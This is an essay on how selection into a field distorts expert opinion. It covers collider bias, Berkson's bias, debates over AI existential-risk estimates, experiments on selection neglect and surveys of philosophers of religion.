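A field that takes the top 36% of the pool has a *v* of 0.29 and a correlation of about −0.55. That is weaker than the −0.8 produced by the either-or rule, which admits the same share of people. The correlation is stronger in stricter fields, rising from −0.47 in a field that takes the top half of the pool to −0.76 in one that takes the top 5%.

Downey applied this kind of cutoff to the real scores of about 1,400 young Americans on the SAT, a college entrance exam. The correlation between maths and verbal scores was 0.73 in the whole group, roughly zero among those with a combined score of at least 1200, and −0.33 among those with at least 1320. So a strong positive correlation between two traits in the pool can disappear or turn negative in a selective group.

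### Able doubters

People often try to settle a disagreement among experts by asking what the most skilled ones think. In the pool, skill was unrelated to belief, since 20% of both the skilled and the unskilled believed the central claim. But the either-or field admitted unskilled people only if they believed it, so all of its unskilled members accept the claim, compared with 20% of its skilled members. This makes the claim wrongly appear to fool the less competent.

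The figure for the skilled members is still useful by itself. Skill guarantees entry to this field, so the 20 skilled members are all the skilled people in the pool, and a poll of them accurately measures what skilled people think. Only the contrast with the unskilled members is misleading. Polling the skilled members fails if believers get in more easily than equally skilled doubters. Under the last rule in the table, half the skilled members are convinced, although only a fifth of the skilled people in the pool are.

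Selection can also hide a real relation. Suppose a field admits 10% of people with neither skill nor conviction and 30% of everyone else, which gives a selection factor of 1/3. If skilled people in the pool have three times the odds of accepting the claim, skill and belief will be unrelated among the members, and an outsider would miss a fact that might count in the claim's favour. Under the strict either-or rule the factor is zero, so the unconvinced members are all skilled whether skill leads people towards the claim or away from it. An outsider therefore can't learn which it is from the members alone, and would have to compare the beliefs of skilled and less skilled people before they chose a field.

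The same caution applies when the believers look more skilled. Suppose 5% of people with neither trait join the field, 10% of those with one and 60% of those with both. In the original pool of 100, where the traits are unrelated, 60% of the convinced members would then be skilled, but only 33% of the unconvinced ones. This gap only reflects how hard it is to get in without both traits, though believers could cite it as proof that competent people come round to their view.

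### Hiring, quotation, invitations and surveys

Later selection can introduce a correlation between skill and conviction in a field that started without one. Imagine a field of 100 members, half of them skilled and half convinced of a claim, with no relation between the two. A journalist looking for quotations calls members who are distinguished or who hold the claim strongly. If the journalist quotes everyone who is skilled or convinced, readers will hear from 50 believers and 25 doubters. Half of those believers are skilled, and so are all of those doubters. A conference organiser who invites the best researchers along with the most committed ones will assemble the same group.

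Hiring can strengthen an existing correlation. If another institution hires away the four members of the either-or field who are both skilled and convinced, the remaining 32 are 16 skilled doubters and 16 unskilled believers. Downey found a similar effect in the SAT scores. In an imaginary college that admits students with 1200 or more but loses those with 1300 or more to better colleges, the correlation between maths and verbal scores is −0.84.

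Answering a survey is another possible collider, because people may reply either because they know the subject well or because they feel strongly about it. Munafò and colleagues studied this problem in a British study that recruited 14,541 pregnant women and followed their families. Researchers later selected 1,018 mother-and-child pairs with DNA samples from several dates. Mothers with a degree were more likely to be selected, and mothers who had smoked were less likely. In the full study, a genetic score for smoking had no clear relation to whether the mother had a degree, with an odds ratio of 1.01. In the smaller group the odds ratio was 1.20, with a wide margin of error from 1.02 to 1.41.

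Random sampling at the last stage does not remove the problem. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* notes that the false correlation also appears when researchers select on something the collider affects, directly or indirectly. A pollster who picks names at random from a conference's guest list will reproduce whatever correlation the invitations created.

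### Disputes over the size of the effect

Epidemiologists have argued since the 1950s about whether the bias is large enough to worry about. In *The Use of Hospital Data* (1954), the biostatistician Arthur Kraus complained of "oversuspiciousness" about hospital data, which then supplied much of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Berkson's example depends on gallbladder disease bringing people to hospital, whereas Kraus argued that smoking brings people to hospital only by causing disease. He gave the example of a population in which 60% of people smoke and smoking is unrelated to lung cancer. Half of the people with lung cancer are in hospital, compared with 0.5% of everyone else, but 60% of the hospital patients in each group smoke, so no false link appears. Walter, in *Berkson's bias and its control in epidemiologic studies* (1980), also found that the bias may be negligible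 if the suspected cause of a disease does not itself put people in hospital. The equivalent for experts is a field in which conviction has no effect on who gets in.

For decades the argument was mostly theoretical. In *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues observed that nobody had backed up the concern with data, and looked for evidence in household surveys of illness and medical care. Catalog of Bias' *Collider bias* describes an example from David Sackett, one of Roberts's co-authors, in which diseases of the joints and muscles were associated with respiratory disease among hospital patients but not in the general population.

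A more recent dispute concerns the "obesity paradox", the finding that among people with certain chronic diseases, those who are obese seem to live longer. Because obesity helps cause many of these diseases, thin patients are more likely to have become ill for another reason, such as smoking, which may also be more likely to kill them. *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox* (Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues, 2016) concluded that this bias is too small to account for most of the effect. *Can collider bias fully explain the obesity paradox?* (Viallon and Dufournet, 2016) replied that the bias can be much larger than Sperrin's team reported, and can produce the whole paradox even in a very simple model.

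*Bounding bias due to selection* (2018) calculates how strong the hidden factor would have to be to account for a result. In one study of patients with coronary artery disease, the risk of death was 1.50 times as high in patients whose body mass index was 10 units lower, with a margin of error from 1.22 to 1.86. A hidden factor equally related to weight and to death would need a risk ratio of about 1.74 with each to make even the lower limit compatible with no effect, which is a substantial relation but not an absurd one. Prostate cancer has the reverse pattern. Heavier men are less likely to be diagnosed with it, with a hazard ratio (a comparison of rates over time) of about 0.9 for every 5 units of body mass index, but more likely to die of it, at about 1.2. Stocks, Häggström and Fritz (2025), in *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox in Prostate Cancer*,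 simulated the bias and found that it could not explain this difference.

*Collider scope* simulates a study that recruits about 500,000 people from a population of 9 million. Some of its researchers had earlier argued that selection would do only modest harm to genetic studies, but they changed their minds after running these simulations. In the simulated population, a genetic score was unrelated to an outcome, but both the outcome and a trait linked to the score affected who took part. With the strongest selection tested, the studies found a false effect of 0.008 standard deviations, and the margin of error excluded zero in all 100 of them. When there was a true effect of 0.030, the studies found 0.020 on average. A false effect as small as 0.008 matters mainly because such large studies look for tiny effects.

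The differences in skill that people see between a field's believers and its doubters are usually too large for weak selection to produce. Take the pool in which 20% are skilled and 20% are convinced, and suppose that either trait doubles a person's chance of joining and both together triple it. Then 27% of the convinced members are skilled, compared with 33% of the unconvinced, a gap that few outsiders would notice. If either trait makes a person ten times as likely to join and both together make them nineteen times as likely, the figures are 32% and 71%. A gap that wide suggests that very few people get in without either trait, or that skill and belief are related in the pool itself.

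## When joining early is itself evidence

In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2021) put the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, counting human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. When the draft appeared on the EA Forum, Rob Bensinger objected that 5% was too low. He also complained that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put AI risk at 1% to 10% in 2017. He guessed that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would have said more than 10% at the time.

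Max Daniel replied that someone can think the risk is lower than these researchers do without thinking them crazy, because their beliefs need correcting for selection. Daniel added that even the direction of the correction is unclear. If everyone's credence comes from an unbiased but noisy process, the people who join are those who overestimated the risk, and the right estimate is lower than theirs. But some people may be better at predicting AI catastrophes or quicker to notice warning signs. If the risk really is high, they will form a "vanguard" that joins early and has more accurate beliefs than the general population.

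### Two fields with the same opinions

Both of Daniel's cases can produce the same survey result. Suppose a pool of people know some basic facts about AI, and those facts support a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9.

In the noise model, everyone has the same evidence, which supports odds of catastrophe of 1 to 9, or a credence of 10%, but some people misjudge it. A fifth of them overrate the odds threefold, giving 1 to 3, or a credence of 25%. Another fifth underrate the odds threefold, giving a credence of 4%, and the rest get it right. Only the people at 25% join the field. The field therefore takes 20% of the pool whether or not a catastrophe is coming, and an outsider should correct its members' 25% back to 10%.

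In the vanguard model, people weigh the facts correctly, but some also notice what looks like a warning sign. If a catastrophe is coming, 30% of the pool notice one. If not, 10% do, because of false alarms. A sign therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the people who see one move from odds of 1:9 to 3:9, which is again a probability of 25%, and join. Their evidence supports that estimate, and an outsider who learns of it should raise their own estimate towards it.

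Every member of either field would say 25% in a survey, so the outsider can't choose between the corrections from their answers alone. The outsider also has to know whether the claim being true made people more likely to join.

Bensinger liked Daniel's correction but doubted that it could explain a large disagreement. Ryan Carey later said that AI safety researchers gave estimates of roughly 30%, while several other people, including Carlsmith, gave estimates of roughly 3%. He thought both sides were biased, because low estimates protect a person's credibility and the researchers were self-selected for severe concern.

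If 3% is the right answer, the researchers overrate the odds about 14-fold. How large people's errors must be to produce this gap depends on how selective the field is. Suppose the errors are normally distributed in log odds. If the field attracts the most worried fifth of its pool, one standard deviation has to be a factor of about 6.5, but if it attracts only the most worried 1%, a factor of 2.7 is enough. A small field with a large pool can therefore be far from the right answer even if most people in the pool make only moderate mistakes.

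The vanguard model requires signs that somebody could have seen early. Bensinger asked what further evidence we would expect to see if disaster from AI were likely. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that people, our existing example of intelligent agents, would chase power and resources more single-mindedly than they do and would be much worse at coordinating, so that nuclear war might have broken out some time after the Second World War. Anyone can observe this kind of evidence, so a vanguard that relied on it would be ahead only in seeing how it bears on AI. If everybody would have seen the same evidence at the time whether the future was dangerous or safe, no one can have joined because of a real sign, and joining has a likelihood ratio of 1.

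### The weight of one entrant

An outsider who cannot tell which kind of field this is might give the two models even odds. A given person then has a 25% chance of joining if the claim is true (the average of 30% and 20%) and a 15% chance if it is false (the average of 10% and 20%). The likelihood ratio is 25/15, or 1.67, so an outsider who initially gave the claim a 10% probability should raise it to 16%.

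The ratio also depends on how many people a noise field takes. It would be 2, halfway between 3 and 1, if the field took 10% of the pool, and 1.5 if it took 30%.

These ratios apply to a person the outsider picked before knowing whether that person joined, such as an old classmate whose judgment the outsider respects. Hearing only that somebody joined provides almost no evidence, because nearly every field has at least one member.

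Doubt about the entry process matters much more when the outsider can count everyone. If 30 people out of a pool of 100 join and the outsider is certain the field is of the vanguard kind, the likelihood ratio is about 4.7 million. If the outsider instead gives even odds to the noise model, the ratio is only 18, because a noise field occasionally attracts 30 people by chance. If 20 people join, the outsider learns almost nothing about the claim, and if only 10 join, the ratio is about 40 to 1 against it.

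### Economic models of who takes part

Economists have studied both mechanisms. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that rational people with different priors who each pick the action they think most likely to succeed tend to pick one whose chances they overestimated. This resembles the noise model, except that the differences come from priors instead of mistakes.

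Auctions have the same problem. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) gives the standard example of companies bidding for an oil lease, each with a private estimate of the value. If they all bid their estimates, the winner pays too much, because everyone else's estimate was lower. A sensible bidder considers in advance what winning would imply about the other estimates, and bids less. Someone about to enter a neglected field could similarly consider what the neglect implies about other people's estimates of its importance.

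Feddersen and Pesendorfer mainly study elections, where well-informed people vote and others abstain. In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that may be cheap or expensive. Everyone prefers the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it is expensive. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think it is 90% likely to be high.

Uninformed voters do best to abstain and leave the decision to people who know the cost of the alternative, even though voting is free and they are fairly sure the status quo is better. One vote changes the result only when the others are nearly tied. If the other uninformed voters all back the status quo, a near-tie can happen only when informed voters back the alternative, which they do only if it is cheap. An uninformed vote for the status quo therefore changes the result only when it is a mistake. If all the uninformed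 voters switched to the alternative, the opposite problem would arise.

A small informed group can then decide a large election. In another example, 36% of voters always support one candidate, 28% always support the other, and 36% are independents, a tenth of whom are informed. Uninformed independents making up 8% of the electorate vote for the second candidate, which cancels the first candidate's lead, and the rest, about 24%, abstain. The informed 3.6% decide the result, and in a large enough electorate the winner is almost certainly the candidate fully informed voters would have chosen.

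Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, in *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*, tested these predictions in the first laboratory study of the subject. They varied the share of committed partisans and people's prior beliefs about the right choice. They found support for the model and clearly rejected naive voting as an explanation. So at least some people allow for what others may know when deciding whether to take part.

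McMurray (2009) analysed elections in which voters' information varies in quality. The least-informed people abstain, but a substantial share of non-experts vote no matter how many experts there are. Society benefits from both the abstentions and these votes. An outsider who listens only to the people who joined early would similarly lose what moderately informed people know.

Research fields differ from these elections in ways that make participation less informative. The voters who abstain want the same result as the informed voters and know that others know more, but people who stay out of AI safety may just find other work more interesting or think the danger is far-fetched. Committed supporters of both sides also vote in the election and partly cancel each other out, while committed opponents of a research field's central claim mostly work elsewhere.

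### A correct early prediction

Outsiders usually can't observe why people joined a field, but they can look at what its early members predicted. Suppose a fifth of fields are skilled, meaning that people joined them as the vanguard model describes, and the rest are noise fields. Early members of skilled fields foresee a surprising event 60% of the time, while those of noise fields do so 20% of the time, by luck. A correct prediction is then three times as likely in a skilled field, so it raises the odds of skill from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. A second, independent success raises the odds to 9:4, or 69%. Two predictions that follow from one assumption, for example that more computing power will make AI more capable, should count as little more than one.

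The chance of skill determines how much weight to give a person's decision to join:

| The field's record | Chance that it is skilled | Likelihood ratio of one entrant | Credence of an outsider who began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions yet | 20% | 1.22 | 12% |
| One miss | 11% | 1.12 | 11% |
| One success | 43% | 1.55 | 15% |
| Two successes | 69% | 2.06 | 19% |
| Certainly skilled | 100% | 3 | 25% |

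In the 1930s the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that splitting uranium would release neutrons, which a nuclear chain reaction requires. Leo Szilard and Isidor Rabi thought it was more likely, and they were right. An essay Bensinger quotes argues that the physics of the time already pointed towards a chain reaction, so Szilard and Rabi were not merely lucky. With the numbers above, a single success would leave the chance of skill below one half. Someone who could confirm that the physics pointed that way would have much better evidence of skill than the success itself.

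The same essay predicts that Eric Drexler, an early advocate of building machines molecule by molecule, will also be vindicated, but calls the question still open. A list of early believers who proved right would include Szilard but, for now, not Drexler.

### Picking out the vindicated fields afterwards

When an outsider notices a field only because its prediction came true, it would be a mistake to discount the success a second time for hindsight. Imagine 100 fields that each predict one surprising event. Twenty are skilled, and 12 of these are right. The other 80 are noise fields, and 16 of them are right by luck. A person who later collects the 28 vindicated fields will find that 12 of them, or 43%, are skilled, the same figure as before. The base rate of one in five already allows for the many fields that could have been lucky.

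But an outsider who starts from a bad base rate will get the wrong answer. Suppose the outsider has only ever heard of vindicated fields and concludes from them that 43% of all fields are skilled. If the outsider then multiplies the odds by 3 for a field's success, the result is 69%. That is the correct figure for a field with two successes, but this field has had only one.

Hindsight also misleads when a field makes many predictions and people remember the best one. If every field makes five independent predictions, 99% of skilled fields and 67% of noise fields will have at least one success. Hearing that a field got something right therefore raises the chance that the field is skilled only from 20% to 27%. If the outsider learns that the other four predictions failed, the chance falls to about 4%.

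### People who always predict disaster

So far we have assumed that noise fields are less likely than skilled ones to foresee a surprising event. That can be wrong, because someone who predicts a crash every year will foresee every crash. If skilled people foresee 60% of crashes and the alternative is someone who always predicts one, a correct prediction lowers the probability of skill from 20% to 13%.

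An accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found support for this in a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a signal do so more often. In a 2020 Harvard Business Review interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell describes forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events (six) had the worst overall record, with forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

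In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation. Each outcome was partly predictable and partly random, with an overall standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew the predictable part. An "extremist" also knew it but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over 10,000 outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

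Lerch and colleagues show that sorting cases by the forecast instead of by the outcome avoids this problem. For a research field, that means listing every surprising thing its early members predicted and counting how many came true. If such events happen in one case out of ten, someone who always predicts them will be right 10% of the time. Someone who foresees 60% of them and gives a false alarm in 5% of the quiet cases will be right 57% of the time when they predict one. Few fields have kept such lists, though forecasting tournaments now do something similar.

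### Counting early information once

An outsider who trusts a vanguard can easily count its evidence twice. Suppose he starts at 10% and meets an early entrant whose credence is 25%. He multiplies his odds by 3 because she joined, then by 3 again because her odds are three times his original odds, and ends at 50%. But she joined because of a warning sign, and her 25% already reflects that sign, so in the vanguard model he should end at 25%.

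The same mistake is harder to see when she has also learned something since joining. If her later research has a likelihood ratio of 2, her odds move from 3:9 to 6:9, or 40%. The outsider should also reach 40%, by multiplying his odds by 3 for the early sign and by 2 for the research. If he multiplies by 3 for her joining and then treats her whole rise from 10% to 40% as new evidence, he will reach 67%. In the noise model, only the research counts, so he should reach 18%. This is one reason to ask specialists what they believed when they joined as well as what they believe now.

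A surprising event can also be evidence in two ways. If AI advances faster than most people expected, everyone should probably expect advanced AI sooner, whether or not anybody predicted the advance. A person who did predict it deserves more trust on related questions, but the outsider should count the advance itself only once when raising their estimate.

Joining early also becomes weaker evidence as the entrants' information spreads. Suppose the early entrants publish the sign that persuaded them, and an outsider reads it, judges it correctly and moves to 25%. The entrants' decision to join now adds nothing, because it was based on that same sign. An outsider who still counted the decision would be counting the sign twice and would arrive at 50%. Joining remains informative if the entrants also saw something they never published, or if outsiders have read the published evidence but can't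 judge its strength. There may still be reason to trust what the entrants say next, because they saw the point before other people did. That reason is weaker for people who joined after the sign became widely known.

### From the pace of AI to its danger

Someone who correctly expected rapid progress in AI has shown some skill in forecasting progress. Whether AI will be dangerous also depends on how the systems behave, whether developers can control them, and how governments and companies respond. The same person may understand these questions less well.

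A field's good record on one question is evidence of skill on another only to the extent that the two skills go together. Suppose 20% of fields are skilled at judging the pace of AI and 20% at judging its danger. Of the fields skilled on pace, 40% are also skilled on danger, compared with 15% of the others. Two successes on pace raise the chance that a field is skilled on pace from 20% to 69%, but the chance that it is skilled on danger only from 20% to 32%. An outsider who began with a 10% estimate of the danger should then move to about 13% on learning that one person joined, instead of the 19% in the table above.

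Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and only one is about timelines. Two of the others are that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, and that making such systems safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. In the discussion of the draft, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano likewise pointed out that a catastrophe requires three steps. People have to be able to build such an AI, they have to decide to build it, and the AI has to disempower humans despite their obvious incentive to prevent it. He thought that existing systems and trends already went much of the way towards showing that people will build powerful AI. Someone who predicted rapid progress early therefore deserves credit for the first step, and perhaps the second, but the third is a different kind of question.

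Carlsmith said he would raise his estimate if people with a well-established history of correctly predicting catastrophes of this broad type decades in advance put the risk above 5%. Such a record would take a very long time to build. Predictions about how AI systems will misbehave in tests are easier to check, and they bear more directly on the danger than predictions about when the systems will arrive.

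Failures should not carry over completely either. With the same numbers, one wrong prediction about pace lowers the chance that someone is good at judging pace from 20% to 11%, but lowers the chance that they are good at judging danger only to 18%. Having wrongly expected advanced AI by 2015 is only weak evidence about how well someone understands what such systems would do.

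## Experiments on whether people correct for missing opinions

To correct for who joined a field, an outsider must notice that some people are missing. *Selection neglect* is the mistake of treating a filtered sample as a random one. It is hard to measure with real experts, because nobody knows exactly which opinions are missing or what the right answer is. Economists have therefore studied it mainly in experiments with numbers, dice and coloured balls, where they can calculate the best guess and compare it with people's answers.

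### Enke's hidden numbers

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people at the University of Bonn to guess the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one of the six and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had chosen, and added some from the other side if there were fewer than three. They then guessed the average, and a more accurate guess could earn them more money. Everyone knew these rules and had to answer questions about them correctly before starting.

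In one round the first number was 150, which suggests an average above 100. To anyone who said so, the computer showed 110, 150 and 110 and hid 50 and 90. These participants couldn't know the two hidden numbers, but they could work out that both were below 100. Each was therefore 50, 70 or 90, or 70 on average, and the best guess was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110

Someone who forgot the hidden numbers and averaged the four visible ones would guess 130. The 74 people who played this version guessed 119.4 on average.

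A control group of 38 people saw the same numbers, but with a 70 shown in place of each hidden low number and a 130 in place of each hidden high one. They had the same information as the others, and their average guess in this round was 109.8.

Enke measures neglect on a scale from 0 (the best guess) to 1 (the average of the visible numbers). Over eight rounds, hiding the numbers raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the statistical method. The individual answers suggest that this average mostly combines people who correct fully with people who don't correct at all. For 60% of participants, the most common response was either full correction or full neglect. About half of the participants were reasonably consistent from round to round, and 87% of these did exactly one or the other. The less consistent participants also leaned towards neglect, by 0.35 on average. A writer who assumes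 that readers have already discounted a field's agreement by half will therefore be wrong about most of them.

### Why people ignore what is hidden

People might neglect hidden numbers because the correction is too hard for them or because the numbers never come to mind. Almost 80% of the people Enke asked could give the average of the numbers above or below 100, so most could do the main step of the correction.

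In another version, the computer hid four of the eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. Participants only had to fill in 100, the average of all possible draws, for each hidden number. If the visible numbers averaged 130, the best guess was 115. Neglect was about as common as before, with many people still averaging only the numbers they saw.

Enke also made the sums harder without making the correction harder. In both versions, any number the computer hid from participants who said "above 100" had to be a 70. The high numbers were all 130 in the easy version and 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150 in the hard one. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower with the easy numbers, and it fell by about as much when people had to average two numbers instead of six. Apparently the harder sums kept people too busy to think about the missing numbers.

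A reminder on the screen to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. People who had played six earlier rounds and learned the right answers did no better than people without this practice. In an earlier set of experiments, participants could revise their guess after seeing what two others had concluded from the same information, but most kept their own. Seeing that others disagree may not be enough to make people consider what they haven't seen.

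### Learning from projects that other people chose

In Enke's game, the information participants saw depended on their own first guess, much as people choose newspapers they agree with. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) studied a case closer to entry into a field, where other people's private judgments determine which results an observer sees.

Participants in Berlin decided whether to fund projects. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, but each participant saw only one of the dice. In the later rounds, funding cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so a project was worth funding if its chance of success was above 29%. If a participant's die showed *s*, the chance was (*s*² − *s*)/200, which is 28% for an 8 and 36% for a 9. To maximize average earnings, a participant should therefore have funded only projects with a 9 or a 10, a fifth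 of the total.

Participants also had a record of projects that the other two members of their group had funded. It showed how often those projects had succeeded for each number on the participant's own die. The other members, however, had based their decisions on different dice. If they funded every project for which their own die showed at least 6, the record would contain too many successes:

| Participant's die | Success rate of all projects | Success rate in the record | Success rate if a perfectly informed computer replaces one member |
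|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 6 | 15% | 30% | 46% |
| 9 | 36% | 60% | 77% |

A participant who trusted the record would fund projects with a 6 or more, which is half of them.

The experiment had 192 participants, 48 in each of four versions. In the last five rounds, people who could see the results of all projects, funded or not, chose to fund 28% of projects, while those who saw only the results of funded projects chose to fund 36%. This 8-point gap is clear evidence of selection neglect, but it is much smaller than the 30-point gap between trusting the record completely and using the best strategy. Even people who saw all the results funded more than the ideal 20%, so they had some other reason to fund too much, perhaps that they enjoyed taking part.

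In a third version, a computer that could see all three dice replaced one member of each group. It funded only projects that were certain to succeed, so it added only successes to the record. A project with a 5 on the participant's die succeeds one time in ten, but in the table it appears to succeed one time in three and so looks worth funding. The human participants funded 42% of projects. Better-informed colleagues therefore made the others' decisions worse. People who judge a career by those who chose it could make a similar mistake, especially if those who chose it could tell in advance that they would do well.

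In the last version, all three members saw the same die, and the excess almost disappeared, with participants funding 29%. If everyone funds projects with a 9, the record contains all of those projects, and their success rate is the true 36%. Selection did no harm here because participants could see what it was based on. Similarly, an outsider who knows what evidence led people into a field can interpret their later success much better.

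Barron and colleagues ran a second experiment online to measure how many people are naive in this way. Each participant made investment choices and also chose in two lotteries with stated odds. The first lottery used the odds that someone who corrected fully would believe, and the second used the odds that someone who trusted the record would believe. The researchers judged participants more naive the closer their investments were to their choices in the second lottery. The vast majority were at least partly naive, though this includes anyone who did not correct fully. People were less naive when the process that produced the data was simpler.

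### Knowing that something is missing, and knowing what

Participants in the Berlin laboratory funded even more projects when nobody had told them how the dice determined success. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) tested more directly whether knowing the rule helps.

Each person had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, which was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red ones. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls with replacement and showed every red ball but only a tenth of the blue ones. The person then guessed how many red balls the urn held. Over the ten rounds, an urn with 10 red balls produces on average 5 visible red draws and 4.5 visible blue ones, so it looks more than half red. An urn with 40 red balls looks 87% red, although everyone knew that no urn was more than 60% red.

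Each of the three groups had 62 people. Those who knew the exact rule guessed 60 red balls 31.3% of the time, close to the correct one-third. Those who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed 60 in 53.1% of cases, and those who had heard nothing about hidden draws did so in 56.6%. Telling people only that some draws were hidden therefore made little difference to their guesses, and it didn't make them more cautious. Confidence rose over the ten rounds in all three groups, and people who didn't know the rule were as confident as those who did.

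People who scored as more reflective on a short reasoning test took the visible balls at face value more consistently when they didn't know the rule, so they were more likely to overestimate the number of red balls. Careful reasoning from a filtered sample can make the error worse if the person never questions the sample.

These results seem to conflict with Enke's, since many of his participants knew the rule and still ignored it. But choosing between three urns is easier than calculating an average, and López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that knowing the rule helps only when the problem is simple enough. The 31.3% figure is also a total for the whole group, so individual mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

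### Police officers and unreported crime

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers with no experience of the problem. González, De Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, tested 182 captains of the National Police of Colombia in September 2025. The captains had served 14 years on average, and many had used crime reports to decide where to send patrols. Only about 31% of crimes in Colombia are reported to the police, and the rate varies a lot from place to place.

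The officers saw the number of reported crimes in two imaginary neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents report in each. They then had to say which neighbourhood had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at a rate of 50% imply 200. When the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, the officers were right 77% of the time. When the neighbourhood with fewer reports had more crime, they were right only 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

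At one point the officers could choose one more fact to see alongside the number of reports, and 36% chose something other than the reporting rate, such as the residents' average age. Officers who had recently planned patrols were 20 percentage points more likely to choose the rate than those from administrative jobs. Later the researchers removed the irrelevant facts so that the reporting rate stood out, but the officers did not neglect it any less. According to an earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), 30% of the officers never corrected for the reporting rate, 20% always did and half sometimes did.

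Enke's reminder worked much better than this change of display, possibly because many of the officers misunderstood how crime data work, whereas most of Enke's participants understood the hidden numbers once they thought of them. The officers who were most aware that crime reports are biased showed little or no neglect in the experiment.

González and colleagues also gave some officers advice from a computer program and told them whether it corrected for reporting rates. In cases where the correction mattered, the officers who had most neglected the rates rejected the corrected advice 69% of the time and the uncorrected advice only 18% of the time. If readers of expert surveys behave the same way, those who most need an adjusted figure will often prefer the unadjusted one.

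### Counting one source several times

Readers can also go wrong when no opinion is missing, because several of the opinions they hear come from the same source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. In one round, four computers independently estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0, and some participants saw these estimates. Others saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, because each estimate after the first had been averaged with the first computer's 12.

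Both groups could work out the same answer. If a report of 10.5 is the average of 12 and another estimate, that estimate must be 9, and the other two can be recovered the same way. The best guess is the average of the four original estimates, 7.75. Averaging the reports gives 9.88, because the first computer's estimate then gets five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median guess was 8 among people who saw the original estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the reports. In nine of the ten rounds, the two groups' guesses differed significantly in the direction expected from double-counting.

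As in Enke's later experiment, people tended either to correct fully or to ignore the problem. Tripling the payment made them take longer but didn't improve their answers. The mistake nearly disappeared when there were only two estimates and one report. Most people also answered correctly if they worked with both the original estimates and the averaged reports during the experiment, which presumably made the difference easy to notice.

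Double-counting makes people follow the shared source too closely, so their estimates can end up too high or too low, depending on the source's own error. A filter that admits only believers always pushes estimates in the believers' direction. Because the error from double-counting varies in direction, it is also hard for people to learn from experience to avoid it. In the example, the true number of items was 10, so people who counted the first computer several times came closer to the truth by luck.

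### From hidden numbers to missing experts

Surveys of specialists don't state what share of people at each level of credence entered the field, so readers usually know less about this selection than most of these participants did. The urn experiment suggests that people in this position mostly treat the sample as representative, even after a warning. A note that "respondents may not be representative" is therefore unlikely to help much. Saying which people are missing and in which direction they would move the result would probably be more useful, as would printing their answers next to the specialists' where someone has collected them.

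On the other hand, readers of expert opinion have reasons to distrust what they see, while the experiments with dice and urns gave participants none. Most people can guess that theologians tended to be religious before they studied theology, and some will dismiss theologians' views for that reason. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often people discount a group too much.

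The hidden items were also numbers, or crimes that the officers only had to count. In Enke's game, a participant could replace each hidden number with 70 after guessing "above 100", or with 130 after guessing "below 100", and get the best possible answer. An argument that nobody has heard has no such substitute. A critic who stayed out of a field might have an objection that refutes its central claim, or one that its members answered years ago, and a reader can't tell which from the number of missing critics. The correct answer for filtered yes-or-no testimony depends on how many people joined and how many stayed out, and treats every missing person's signal as equally informative. A reader who gives each missing critic the same weight as a specialist has avoided selection neglect, but may still misjudge how much the critics' objections are worth.

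## Surveys of philosophers of religion

For most fields, nobody has recorded what members believed when they joined or what similar people outside the field believe. Philosophy of religion is a partial exception. Several surveys have compared its specialists with other philosophers, and one included questions about why the specialists chose the field and whether their religious beliefs had changed.

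### Theists inside and outside the field

The PhilPapers surveys, run by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers in 2009 and 2020, asked professional philosophers questions such as whether God exists. The main sample in 2009 had 931 respondents. According to Helen De Cruz's *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, 72.3% of the 47 philosophers of religion among them accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 11.6% of the others. Kraay's *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion* (2013) gives counts for a larger group of respondents with doctorates. It included 101 philosophers of religion, of whom 70 were theists, which leaves 225 theists among the 1,702 others.

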